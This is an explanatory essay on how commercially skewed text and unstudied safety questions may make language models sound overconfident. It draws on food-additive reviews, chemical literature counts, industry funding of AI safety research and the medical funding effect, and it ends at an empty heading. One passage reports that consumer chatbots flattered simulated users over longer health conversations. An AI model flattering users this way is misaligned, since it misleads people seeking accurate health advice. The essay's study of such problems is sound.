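# Commercially skewed text and language models' confidence on under-researched safety questions

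## What do "undone science", "agnotology" and "model confidence" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents, called its corpus. People often ask these models whether medicines, foods, chemicals and devices are safe. Much of the text about these products comes from the companies that sell them, and research money funds only some of the safety questions. A topic has a *commercial skew* when the amount or slant of the text about it follows commercial interest more closely than it follows the evidence. The concern is that a model that learned from such text, or looks up answers in it, will sound more confident than the studies justify.

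Suppose someone finds "E 555" on a tub of shimmering cake decorations and asks a model whether it is safe to eat. E 555 is potassium aluminium silicate, or mica, a mineral that helps give food pigments a pearly sheen, and European Union law permits it. A European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) panel re-examined it in *Re‐evaluation of sodium aluminium silicate (E 554) and potassium aluminium silicate* (Younes, Aquilina and colleagues, 2020). The panel found no toxicological data on mica taken by mouth and concluded that it could not assess the additive's safety. A commercial database of European products listed 151 with E 555 on the label between 2015 and 2020, including supplements, baking mixes and chocolates.

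### No harm found, or nobody looked

"There is no evidence that E 555 is harmful" would be a true answer to that question, and a bad one. The same sentence is roughly true of the sweetener acesulfame K, where it means something else entirely. Castle, Andreassen and colleagues (2025), in *Re‐evaluation of acesulfame K (E 950) as food additive*, went through the human and animal studies and found no adverse effects across doses spanning more than three orders of magnitude. For general toxicity and for harm to the blood, kidneys and liver, they rated the animal evidence that such effects are absent as high. That let them set an acceptable daily intake of 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. (Even here there were holes. The human evidence on birth outcomes was inadequate, and nobody had run toxicity experiments on one impurity, 5-chloro-acesulfame.)

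E 554 (sodium aluminium silicate), a close chemical relative of mica, falls between these two. In 1973 a laboratory fed it to pregnant mice, rats, hamsters and rabbits at up to 1,600 mg per kilogram a day and found no effects it could attribute to the treatment. But only 19 of the 32 mated mice in the top-dose group were pregnant at term, a result left unexplained, too few rabbits were pregnant, and the written reports lacked detail. Younes and colleagues judged the studies too limited to use. They also estimated that children who took supplements containing E 554 could exceed EFSA's weekly limit for aluminium from that source alone. In July 2026, Rincon (2026) still listed the follow-up on E 554 as ongoing in *Update on the FAF WG Re-evaluation&Follow-up*, a presentation to the panel.

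The underlying mistake is to treat a failure to find an effect as evidence that there is none. Altman and Bland (1995) took their title from the statisticians' slogan against it, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. By convention, researchers call a result "not significant" when its P value is above 5%, and readers then take this to mean "no effect", but a small study can easily miss a real effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that the usual test can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, never for it. Supporting that hypothesis requires other tools, such as an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter.

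Finding no illness is stronger evidence of safety when more people have been studied. Suppose researchers watch *n* people and none falls ill. If the true rate of illness were *p*, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The data are therefore compatible with any rate from zero up to 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* gives this as the "rule of three". With 30 subjects the true rate could still be as high as 10%, and with 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. Mica has had no subjects, so the data put no upper limit on its rate.

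Some reviewers set a formal standard for the stronger claim. *The effect of occupational exposure to noise on ischaemic heart disease, stroke and hypertension*, a review for the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization, uses the grade "evidence of lack of harmfulness". This grade requires consistent results from well-conducted studies, more than one of them in humans, over the full range of exposures that people meet. It also requires that future studies be unlikely to change the conclusion much. The evidence on acesulfame K comes somewhere near that standard for several organs, at least in animals.

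The phrase "no evidence" is common in ordinary prose, but it does not by itself show whether anybody looked for evidence. *Epistemologies of evidence-based medicine* reports that the word "evidence" occurs 4,402 times in a collection of internet texts. The word just before it is "no" in 229 of those places, and only "the" and "of" are more common there. A model that learns from such prose is therefore trained on many examples of this ambiguous phrase.

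### Undone science and agnotology

Sociologists call some research gaps *undone science*, which Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, define as areas of research that social movements or other civil society groups regard as promising broad benefit but that remain "unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored". Because the definition depends partly on who wants the research, a publication count alone can't identify undone science. For instance, the environmental causes of breast cancer are undone science to one part of the patient movement, while most advocates and the main research networks may think the subject not worth pursuing.

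Frickel and colleagues explain undone science mostly in terms of power. They argue that elites set the agenda for both public and private funding, so research tends to follow elite assumptions and interests. They stress that this is only a tendency, since funders differ, elites disagree among themselves, and some projects need no grant. Scientists also sometimes drop a line of work because activists have made it unpleasant to continue. Some undone science may be *undoable*. Environmentalists who wanted to phase out chlorine chemistry argued that no programme could ever test tens or hundreds of thousands of chlorinated substances and by-products one at a time. If they were right, "we don't know" will remain the correct answer about many of those substances, however much anyone spends on testing.

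Edible silver (E 174) is an example of a research gap that persisted after officials identified it. EFSA found the data insufficient in 2016. The European Commission asked companies for more data in 2018, and one group of producers replied in 2021. Its submission included genotoxicity studies using a method no regulator had validated, and Andreassen, Aquilina and colleagues (2025) still could not reach a conclusion on safety in *Follow‐up of the re‐evaluation of silver (E 174) as a food additive*. Strictly, this is undone science only if people outside government and industry want the work done, but a gap that a regulator has listed is at least closely related and much easier to find.

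*Agnotology*, a wider term, is the study of how ignorance arises and persists, whether or not anyone intends it. Proctor and Schiebinger (2008) proposed it in *Agnotology* as a counterpart to epistemology, the study of knowledge. In the opening chapter, Proctor divides ignorance into three kinds but admits that the division is somewhat arbitrary.

Some ignorance is created deliberately. From the 1950s, American cigarette makers paid for advertisements, press releases and research bodies to spread the message that nobody had yet proved smoking harmful. A 1969 internal memo from the company Brown & Williamson included the words "Doubt is our product." The cigarette makers dismissed epidemiology as mere statistics, and when tobacco tar gave mice tumours, they conceded only that it contained "mouse carcinogens".

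Other ignorance arises because people who study one thing neglect another, and what they neglect can stay lost. European colonisers brought quinine home from the tropics because they needed it, but they left behind local women's knowledge of plants that cause abortion, perhaps without anyone deciding to. Proctor notes that the line between deliberate and inadvertent neglect is often unclear. The remaining kind is the ignorance everyone starts with, such as the unanswered questions scientists cite in their grant applications.

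In principle, agnotology covers mica and tobacco equally, but Wehling (2021) complains in *Why Science Does Not Know* that its practitioners have concentrated almost entirely on companies that sow doubt. In those cases the knowledge exists, and someone is trying to make it look uncertain. Undone science, by contrast, is usually a *known unknown*, a gap that at least somebody can name. Agnotology has kept growing, and the newer collection by Proctor and Schiebinger (2025), *Ignorance Unmasked*, covers sugar, meat and the algorithmic spread of misinformation.

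Wehling's contrast matters for language models because the tobacco companies' text made people less sure of something the evidence supported, while reassuring text about an untested product makes people more sure of something the evidence doesn't address. A habit of mind or a correction to a model that fixes one of these problems won't necessarily fix the other.

### How a model answers, and how sure it sounds

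Training starts by splitting the corpus into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program computes a penalty by comparing these probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce that penalty. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

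The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Imagine that the words "Mica in food is" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed 90 times by "safe" and 10 times by "untested". A model that gives "safe" probability *p* and "untested" the rest has an average penalty of

−[0.9 ln *p* + 0.1 ln(1 − *p*)],

which is smallest when *p* = 0.9. Nothing in that expression refers to studies. The 90 sentences could rest on 90 experiments or could all copy one press release, and the best forecast of the text would be the same.

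This example is simplified. Real models generalise across millions of contexts instead of counting one phrase. Developers also remove many duplicates, and further rounds of training (on human ratings, or on questions with checkable answers) change what the finished model says and how firmly. The arithmetic shows what the first stage of training rewards, but experiments are needed to show whether a finished model's confidence follows the amount of text.

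*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models can reliably pass on well-founded claims but have no access to the reasons that make them well founded. This is a philosophical position rather than a measured result, and a model's ability to summarise a toxicology study is some evidence against it. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) draws a more immediately useful distinction between hallucinations, which a model invents, and ordinary errors, which it faithfully reproduces from its training data. Overconfidence about mica that came from the training data would be an ordinary error, so a method that only detects inventions could miss it.

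In *retrieval*, a search system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model then answers using both these passages and what it learned in training. For E 555, this could help a great deal if the search finds EFSA's opinion. If it finds only shops that sell edible glitter, the model gets more reassuring text but still has no study to draw on.

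*Stated confidence* is the certainty an answer expresses. A researcher can measure it by asking the model for a number ("How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that this is correct?") or by grading the answer's wording, from "definitely" down to "it is unclear". "Model confidence" can also mean the probability the model assigns internally to the token "yes" rather than "no", or how often it gives the same answer when asked many times. These measures can differ from each other and from stated confidence, and a user normally sees only the wording.

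A model's stated confidence is *calibrated* when it matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and another 100 at 60%, it is perfectly calibrated when 90 of the first hundred and 60 of the second are right. If only 70 of the first hundred are right, the model is overconfident by 20 points in that group.

A model can look well calibrated overall and still be overconfident on one group of questions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence. It gets 875 of 950 questions about well-studied products right (92%), but only 25 of 50 questions about little-studied ones (50%). Its overall accuracy is 90%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, although it is overconfident by 40 percentage points on the little-studied products.

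No tester can mark the claim "E 555 is safe" right or wrong, because nobody knows whether mica is safe. A tester can still mark claims about the state of the evidence, such as "there are no toxicity studies of mica taken by mouth". A model may be well calibrated on one kind of claim and poorly calibrated on the other.

A single percentage also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one coin has never been tossed and every possible bias is equally likely, while another has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. But the 95% range for the true rate of heads is 2.5% to 97.5% for the untossed coin and about 47% to 53% for the other. If each coin is then tossed and lands heads, the estimate rises to 67% for the first and stays at 50%, to the nearest whole number, for the second.

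Similarly, a model might put the chance that a substance is harmful at 50% because nobody has studied it, or because forty studies disagree. A single good experiment would change the first estimate a lot and is therefore worth running, whereas a forty-first study would probably settle little in the second case. If the model gives only the number, users get the same advice in both cases.

### Four kinds of topic

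The *evidence base* of a claim is the number and quality of the independent studies behind it, not the number of documents that repeat it. Topics fall into four kinds, depending on whether their evidence base is strong or weak and whether many or few documents repeat their claims.

| | Strong evidence base | Weak evidence base |
|---|---|---|
| **Much text** | Acesulfame K | Edible silver, possibly |
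| **Little text** | Acetylacetamide, an impurity in acesulfame K that toxicologists have examined | 5-chloro-acesulfame, the impurity without toxicity experiments |

The columns are based on EFSA's opinions. The rows are guesses, because EFSA grades studies but does not count web pages. Sorting the topics properly would require counting both studies and web pages.

A model that follows its training text will mostly do well where text is plentiful and the evidence is strong. Where both are scarce, the model has little to imitate, so it may express uncertainty or give an answer taken from a better-known related topic. Problems arise when text is plentiful but the evidence is weak, because the model can then learn a fluent and consistent answer that no body of research supports. That answer may still be true. Mica may well be harmless to eat, for example, but the research would not justify certainty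 about it.

Mica is hard to place because few people write about the toxicology of E 555, but plenty of text covers it by implication. Industrial News' *European Food Safety Authority confirms safety of silica as food additive* says that only substances that have passed testing receive E numbers. This trade article is about a different additive, silica, and quotes a marketing director for specialty silica. Mica has an E number but no oral toxicity data. General reassurance like the article's can fill a topic that has little specific text, even if nobody intends to deceive.

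People often confuse a lack of research with slanted research. On a slanted topic, there are many studies, but interested parties paid for much of the research, and such studies tend to report results that favour the sponsor (the *funding effect*). A careful reader can look up who paid, give those studies less weight, and see what the rest support. Discounting every company-funded study would not help a model with mica (E 555), because the studies are missing, and the model needs to detect that.

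## Which safety questions go unstudied, and what part does money play?

Mica is only one example, so it can't show how common such gaps are or why they arise. Answering those questions requires counting studies across thousands of substances. Chemistry is one of the few fields where this is practical, because the Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS), a division of the American Chemical Society, gives each substance a registry number and tags scientific articles with the numbers of the substances they discuss.

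### Thousands of papers on copper

Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011), in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, used these tags to find out which chemicals environmental scientists wrote about from 2000 to 2009. They narrowed 274 journals in environmental science, public health and toxicology to 78 by dropping those that seldom dealt with specific chemicals or that a standard medical index left out. These 78 journals had published 119,636 articles with at least one tag. The articles had 760,056 tags in total (called links in the paper), a little over six each.

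The 20 substances with the most links accounted for 12% of all links in a database that covers several thousand. Each appeared in roughly 2,000 to 10,000 articles, and the top ten were all metals or metalloids. Copper had the most links, with 9,573, followed by lead with 8,926.

Grandjean and colleagues then looked up 13 chemicals that industry makes in large volumes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had marked them as high priorities in 2006 because too little was known about their hazards and people's exposure to them. Together the 13 had 352 links in ten years, while copper alone had 27 times as many. One chemical, 1,3-dichlorobenzene, accounted for 242 of the 352, leaving 110 for the other twelve. According to the paper's text, five of the chemicals had no links, but its table shows four with none and one with a single link.

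Some of the zero counts may be too low. One is for a form of benzalkonium chloride, a common disinfectant that is also listed under other registry numbers, and the researchers concede that they could have missed articles as a result. Links are also a crude measure, because a paper that measured lead in one batch of river mud counts as much as a full review of lead poisoning, and a toxicity test that a company sent to a regulator but never published doesn't count at all. Still, no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

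The EPA's list had little visible effect. The 13 chemicals received 36 links a year before 2007 and 39 a year from 2007 to 2009, though three years is a short time to win a grant, do the research and publish it. Triclocarban, an antibacterial once common in soap, was an exception, rising from eight links in 2000–2006 to 35 in 2007–2010.

### The Matthew effect, and whether the data show it

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists get more credit for their work than unknown ones do, and so become more famous. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. Grandjean and colleagues suggest that the effect also applies to chemicals, and that researchers write about copper partly because so many others already have.

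Their test compares the data with what would happen if prominence made no difference. Suppose the literature on every chemical grows at the same average rate, however large it already is. The sizes then settle towards a Pareto distribution, in which the chemical at rank *r* has

*N*(*r*) = *C r*^(−*a*)

articles, where *C* and *a* are constants. Taking logarithms gives log *N* = log *C* − *a* log *r*, so a plot of log *N* against log *r* is a straight line. If growth depends on size, the line bends. To look for a bend, one adds a term *b*(log *r*)² to the equation and asks whether *b* differs from zero. For the top 100 chemicals it did (p < 0.001), and the authors took this as support for a Matthew effect.

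The line bends, but in a direction that counts against their claim. From rank 1 to rank 10, the number of links falls by a factor of 2.2, from 9,573 to 4,311. From rank 10 to rank 100, it falls by a factor of about seven, to roughly 600. A straight line would fall by the same factor both times, and if the leaders were pulling away from the rest, the curve would be steepest at the top, where it is flattest. One likely reason is that a single instrument can measure several metals at once, so copper, lead, zinc and cadmium often share a paper. The top 20 also lost a little ground over the decade, as the annual number of articles about them grew by 70% while the total number of links doubled.

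The data do show that the well-known chemicals stayed well known while the EPA's 13 remained obscure, whether or not being well known itself attracted more research. The ranking of the top 20 in 2009 was much like the ranking in 2000, and all of them had already attracted a good deal of research in the previous century.

### How many chemicals has anyone looked at?

In *How Many Chemicals in Commerce Have Been Analyzed in Environmental Media?*, Muir, Getzinger and colleagues (2023) searched the whole CAS literature database for substances that scientists had analysed as pollutants between 1978 and 2018. After removing foods, minerals and other unlikely contaminants, they had 19,776 substances. The 100 most often reported accounted for 34% of all the reports. In a broader search that went back to 1966, the share of those same 100 rose from 22% to 37% over fifty years. Part of that rise is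 probably due to the method rather than to growing concentration, because the researchers chose the 100 by their totals for the whole period and most of the papers are recent.

Writers often compare the 19,776 with the over 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for production and use, a count that *Toward a Global Understanding of Chemical Pollution* (2020) reached by pooling 22 official inventories from 19 countries and regions. In May 2026, Qiu, Gago-Ferrero and colleagues still relied on both figures in *Advancing the Discovery of Emerging Contaminants*, and concluded that scientists had analysed less than 10% of registered chemicals in the environment.

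Dividing one number by the other gives just under 6%, but the two lists cover different things. The 19,776 include pesticides, medicines and breakdown products that nobody ever registered as industrial chemicals, while the 350,000 leave pesticides and medicines out. Muir and colleagues made the proper comparison themselves. They removed pesticides and medicines from their list, matched the rest against the public inventories of the United States, the European Union and China, and found 4,253 matches, or 4.8% of the three inventories combined. (Their abstract turns this round and gives about 5% as the share of *measured* substances that appear on the inventories. By their own counts that share is about a quarter.)

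So the popular figure is roughly right, partly by luck, but many of the 350,000 aren't single substances that a laboratory could look for. A summary of the inventory work from the University of York counts about 157,000 discrete chemicals and 75,000 polymers, mixtures and other substances whose exact composition is often unknown. Registered chemicals also aren't necessarily in use. About 40,000 chemicals are active in US commerce, according to *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology* (2026).

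Finding a chemical in a river also doesn't show whether it is toxic, so other authors have counted other kinds of study. *Manufactured Chemicals and Children's Health* (Consortium for Children's Environmental Health, 2025) estimated how many chemicals have had toxicity tests. *A Hazard-Based Approach Enables the Efficient Identification of Chemicals of Concern* (Hader, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) looked at plastics. *The Blood Exposome and Its Role in Discovering Causes of Disease* (2014) searched the medical literature for chemicals found in human blood. *Critical Assessment of the Chemical Space Covered by LC–HRMS Non-Targeted Analysis* (2023) reviewed studies that screen a sample for anything they can detect.

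| What counts as studied | Which chemicals | How many | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody measured it in the environment | Industrial chemicals on the US, EU and Chinese inventories | 4.8% | Muir and colleagues |
| Somebody tested it for toxicity | Manufactured chemicals | Fewer than 20% | Consortium for Children's Environmental Health |
| Major regulatory databases hold hazard data on it | More than 16,000 chemicals linked to plastics | Over 10,000 have none | Hader and colleagues |
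| Papers discuss it as a risk factor for disease | 960 chemicals found in blood | 336 (35%) | *The Blood Exposome* |
| Broad screening studies picked it up | Chemicals on a large list relevant to human and environmental exposure | About 2% | *Critical Assessment* |

These percentages shouldn't be averaged or ranked because their denominators differ. The plastics gap has not closed since Hader and colleagues wrote. *Tackling the global plastic pollution crisis*, from September 2026, still reports more than 10,000 plastics chemicals without hazard data, and more than 9,000 with no public information on which plastics contain them. Citations are also uneven among chemicals that have been studied. Among the 336 blood chemicals with any citations as risk factors, the median had 7.5 and cholesterol had 4,499.

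### Why a chemical goes unstudied

Grandjean and colleagues have no data on who paid for any of their 119,636 articles, so they can't show that these numbers result from companies preferring not to know. They list access to funding as a likely cause, along with several others, some of which are better supported by evidence.

Cheap measurement is probably the best-supported explanation. Laboratories can measure metals quickly with an inexpensive atomic absorption spectrometer, and a week's work may yield enough results for a paper. That fits a top ten of only metals and metalloids, although the ranking alone is weak evidence because metals are also toxic, widespread and permanent. The timing is more persuasive, as Muir and colleagues report that the number of substances appearing in the literature for the first time jumped in the mid-1990s, when laboratories were adopting instruments that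 could detect compounds the older methods missed. These first appearances peaked at 1,600 a year in 2012.

Regulation can both prompt research and narrow it to a few substances. Muir and colleagues trace this concentration back to the 1970s, when governments drew up their first lists of priority pollutants. Being on such a list leads to routine monitoring and gives suppliers a reason to sell the pure reference samples that a laboratory needs to confirm its findings. Being on an ordinary inventory of chemicals has little effect. The EPA's 13 priorities may have produced no results because the agency was only asking for information, and nobody had to monitor anything as a result.

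Laws that require data seem to have more effect. US pesticide law requires toxicity data before a product can go on sale, whereas the law on industrial chemicals doesn't. After Congress passed a law in 1996 that demanded data on pesticide hazards to children, federally funded research on children's environmental health expanded substantially, according to the Consortium. The law may not explain that expansion, because this is one case without a comparison group and an influential report on the same subject had come out three years earlier. Comparing pesticides with other chemicals doesn't isolate the effect of the law either, because pesticides are designed to be poisonous and farmers spray them on food, which is a good reason to study them more.

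Academic habit is the hardest explanation to confirm. Grandjean and colleagues find it plausible that supervisors who built their careers on metals suggest metals to their students, and that grant reviewers favour substances they know. But habit would produce a stable ranking, and so would a sensible policy of studying lead for as long as people are still exposed to it. They did not try to judge which of the thousands of papers on lead had been worth writing.

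Laboratories are also in short supply. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, from May 2026, discusses the American laboratory director Richard Schoettger, whose staff had carried out 1,587 acute toxicity tests on 271 chemicals by 1980. He concluded that there were far too few facilities and trained people to do the testing needed, and the article finds that this is still the case. With so little capacity, most chemicals would go untested even if companies had no influence over which ones were chosen.

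Unlike the other causes, secrecy can make a chemical look unstudied when somebody has studied it. It is also one of the few causes for which there are figures. In the global inventory, companies had claimed the identity of over 50,000 chemicals as confidential, and up to 70,000 more had descriptions too vague to identify them. Outside toxicologists can't order a sample of a substance they can't identify. Qiu and colleagues write that industry and the authorities already hold much of the missing data on production volumes and hazards. Outsiders don't know how much of the gap would close if that data were published.

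That leaves commercial money. A company might steer researchers away from an awkward question, or there may be nobody who would earn anything by answering it. The nearest thing to direct evidence in this literature concerns companies that did not do work they had agreed to do. Grandjean and colleagues recount that the US chemical industry joined a voluntary programme to produce basic toxicity data on 3,000 high-volume chemicals, and that late, incomplete and poor-quality submissions derailed it. But a large commercial interest in leaving a chemical unstudied does not always prevent research. Refiners had such an interest in lead, since for decades they added about 100,000 tons of a lead compound to American petrol every year, yet lead became the second most studied chemical on the list.

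To isolate the effect of money, a study would have to compare chemicals that are equally easy to measure, equally common and equally suspect, but that differ in how much a company stands to lose. It could also track what gets studied before and after a sudden change in who pays for the research. None of the counts above was designed to do either. They show that neglect is widespread and lasting, and that cheap instruments and legal duties are likely causes. It is still reasonable to suspect that commercial interests influence which chemicals get studied.

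The reason a chemical has few published studies may make little difference to a language model, since the training corpus will contain few papers on it either way and sales text can fill the gap. But the reason matters a good deal for the remedy. Publishing confidential files would make existing knowledge available to models, but it would not help with a substance that nobody has ever tested.

### Research on the safety of AI

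Language models are also products whose safety people ask about, and the companies that make them write much of the research on them. This makes AI a useful second case, though here the companies' role is openly known.

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, looked for company authors in 58,687 papers from the main conferences and journals of natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. They used software to search each author's stated affiliation for company names and abbreviations such as "GmbH". At least one author had a company affiliation in 27.65% of the papers. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Only 2.68% of all the papers were written by company authors alone, so most of the papers with a company author were collaborations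 with universities.

Under the study's definition, every such paper has a conflict of interest, whether or not anyone acted on it. The study counted only affiliations, so it misses a professor who works on a company grant but lists only a university, and fully counts a company employee who writes about Finnish grammar. It warns, based on experience in medicine and other fields, that industry ties could shift research agendas, but it did not examine what the papers were about.

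In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined the topics of 9,439 papers on generative AI, written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They credited each institution for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. They used a language model to identify 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. Separately, they searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and effects of AI, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

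These topics came up in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues conclude that company laboratories severely neglect the risks of AI in actual use. They attribute this to commercial incentives and to a preoccupation with existential risk, the chance that advanced AI destroys or permanently cripples humanity. The low totals are more striking than the difference between companies and universities, which comes from two topics. In their table, universities published 53 papers on medical settings and 53 on misinformation, against nine and eight from companies. Without those topics, the shares are about 3% for both groups. On hallucinations and coding errors, companies published nearly as many papers as universities (24 against 28), though their total output was less than half as large.

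Universities have no chatbot to sell, yet they published only 16 papers on persuasion, addiction and similar effects, about the same share of their output as the companies' six. This weakens the commercial explanation that companies have less reason to study persuasion because a chatbot that invents facts is hard to sell, while a persuasive one may not be. Strauss and colleagues also did not test incentives against other explanations, and their keyword search was rather narrow. For medicine it included words such as "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss a paper that referred only to patients.

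*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a smaller survey, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches to safe development. It found no papers on two other approaches that academics and civil society had begun to explore. One was multi-agent safety, the study of risks that arise when AI systems interact. AI research moves fast, so these gaps may have closed since then.

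Medical research on language models lacks strong studies more than it lacks papers. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design, the kinds that can provide evidence of what happens when clinicians use a model. Among papers on safety guardrails, the share was 0.7%. The papers also studied increasingly old models. The newest model a paper named had been out for an average of four months at the start of 2023 and eighteen months by mid-2026.

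Randomised trials were especially out of date, with 62% testing a model family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs, so the authors infer that the problem is which models researchers choose, not how long trials take. This doesn't quite follow, because a two-year trial that started with a brand-new model could easily end up in the discontinued group. The comparison also included only 22 trials of current models. Both explanations concern the pace and habits of research, and the study has no data on funding.

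Independent researchers also have trouble testing chatbots, partly because of secrecy like that around chemicals. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) invented users with different locations, beliefs and circumstances to find out whether consumer chatbots give different health advice to different kinds of people. Single factual questions got stable answers, which hid the flattery that emerged over longer conversations. The chatbots' makers don't disclose whether location, cookies or earlier chats affect an answer, so the team couldn't trace a difference to its cause. Terms of service and bot detection ruled out large-scale testing. Scoring for accuracy missed problems of tone and omission, and the models changed without notice, so tests couldn't be repeated reliably.

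The paper describes one team's experience and gives no figures on how often each obstacle arose. But only the companies can remove some of these obstacles, and they have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI wrote HealthBench, a test of how well models handle conversations about health, and runs it on its own models. The test may still be a good one, but an outsider who wanted to check its results against what patients see would face the same obstacles.

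### Would anyone else pay?

Companies can fairly reply that they pay for a lot of safety work that nobody else would fund. This claim has some support. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, 16% of company papers on generative AI dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers. Company papers on safety also attract far more citations. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that university researchers often need industry partners to get access to large datasets and expensive equipment. And where the law requires toxicity tests, as it does for pesticides, the company that wants to sell the product has to supply them, at a cost few taxpayers would choose to cover.

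The numbers don't support "nobody else", at least for AI. Universities published about 430 safety papers and companies about 240. Safety made up a smaller share of the universities' papers (12%, against 16% for companies), but they published more than twice as many papers overall. The category is also broad enough to include work on getting models to follow instructions reliably, which a company would want to do for its product anyway. The reply is most convincing for research that needs access to unreleased models or to records of how customers use them, but companies can hardly take full credit for that research when their control over access is the main reason outsiders can't do it.

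Paying for safety tests is also separate from running them. Even the Consortium for Children's Environmental Health, a strong critic of the chemical industry, wants manufacturers to keep paying for toxicity tests, but it would forbid them to run the tests or control the laboratories that do. This rule would make the funding effect less of a worry, but it would not by itself determine which questions get studied. For that, a regulator would have to choose the questions and keep the product off the market until they were answered.

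## How can accurate studies add up to a false belief?

A careful reader can notice when nobody has studied a product, but will find it harder to notice when a set of sound studies is an unrepresentative sample of all the studies that somebody ran or could have run. The best measurements of how company money affects the published record come from medicine, where most trial reports declare who funded them.

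### How large is the funding effect?

The standard figures come from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four co-authors for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that each compare company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers draw on more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

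The trials in *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* illustrate a ratio of 1.27, with 85% of industry-funded trials having a positive main result, against 67% of the others. Food research shows a similar pattern. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry, none was unfavourable to the drink, whereas seven of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding were.

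The review has much less evidence on safety. Only four papers compared how sponsored and other studies reported harms, and the pooled ratio of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies could therefore be a third less likely than others to report favourable results on harms, or almost three times as likely. Cochrane calls the harms results "similar" but rates this evidence as very low in quality. "Unknown" would be more accurate because, as Altman and Bland pointed out, failing to find a difference does not show that there is none.

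Poor study quality doesn't explain the difference in efficacy results. Lundh and his co-authors found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, concealed which treatment came next, followed patients up or chose which outcomes to report, and sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding. They inferred a bias that the standard quality checks can't detect. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83), so part of the slant seems to enter when authors write up their findings.

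A more innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) controls for this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. Wyeth, for example, paid for fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. With other funders, it did better in one trial out of three. Across 509 published trials, a drug's advantage over the other treatments was 49% larger when its manufacturer was involved.

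Differences in dose, trial length and the patients enrolled explained only about 4% of that gap, though with a very wide margin of error. Missing trials seemed to matter far more. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010, only 23% had results in the data. Oostrom estimates that unpublished trials account for between 50% and 90% of the effect. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the unseen trials resemble the few unpublished ones that came to light. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, but other transparency rules changed in the same years.

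More recent reviews have found a smaller effect, or none. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) covered 2,725 trials and compared commercially funded trials with others in the same meta-analysis, which addressed much the same question. It reported the result as a ratio, where a value below 1 means that commercially funded trials exaggerate the benefit. The ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, which is compatible with no effect. Where the original researchers had assessed the risk that the funder influenced the trial, and not just who paid, the ratio was 0.88, an exaggeration of 12%. A larger project by much of the same team, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues), assembled 4,936 trials. A preliminary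 analysis of about a fifth of them gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96).

These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because Lundh's review counted how often studies were favourable, while the later work measured the size of the benefit. A large trial is more likely than a small one to find a modest benefit statistically significant, even if both estimate it correctly. Comparisons within a meta-analysis also include only trials that address the same question and that reviewers could find. Oostrom's comparison holds the question fixed too, so its much larger effect is harder to reconcile. That effect may be peculiar to psychiatry, where an observer scores the patient's behaviour, and it was clear only for antidepressants. On a well-defined question, funding may shift the average published result by around 10%, not counting the effects of unpublished studies and of questions that nobody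 funded.

### Seven studies out of ten

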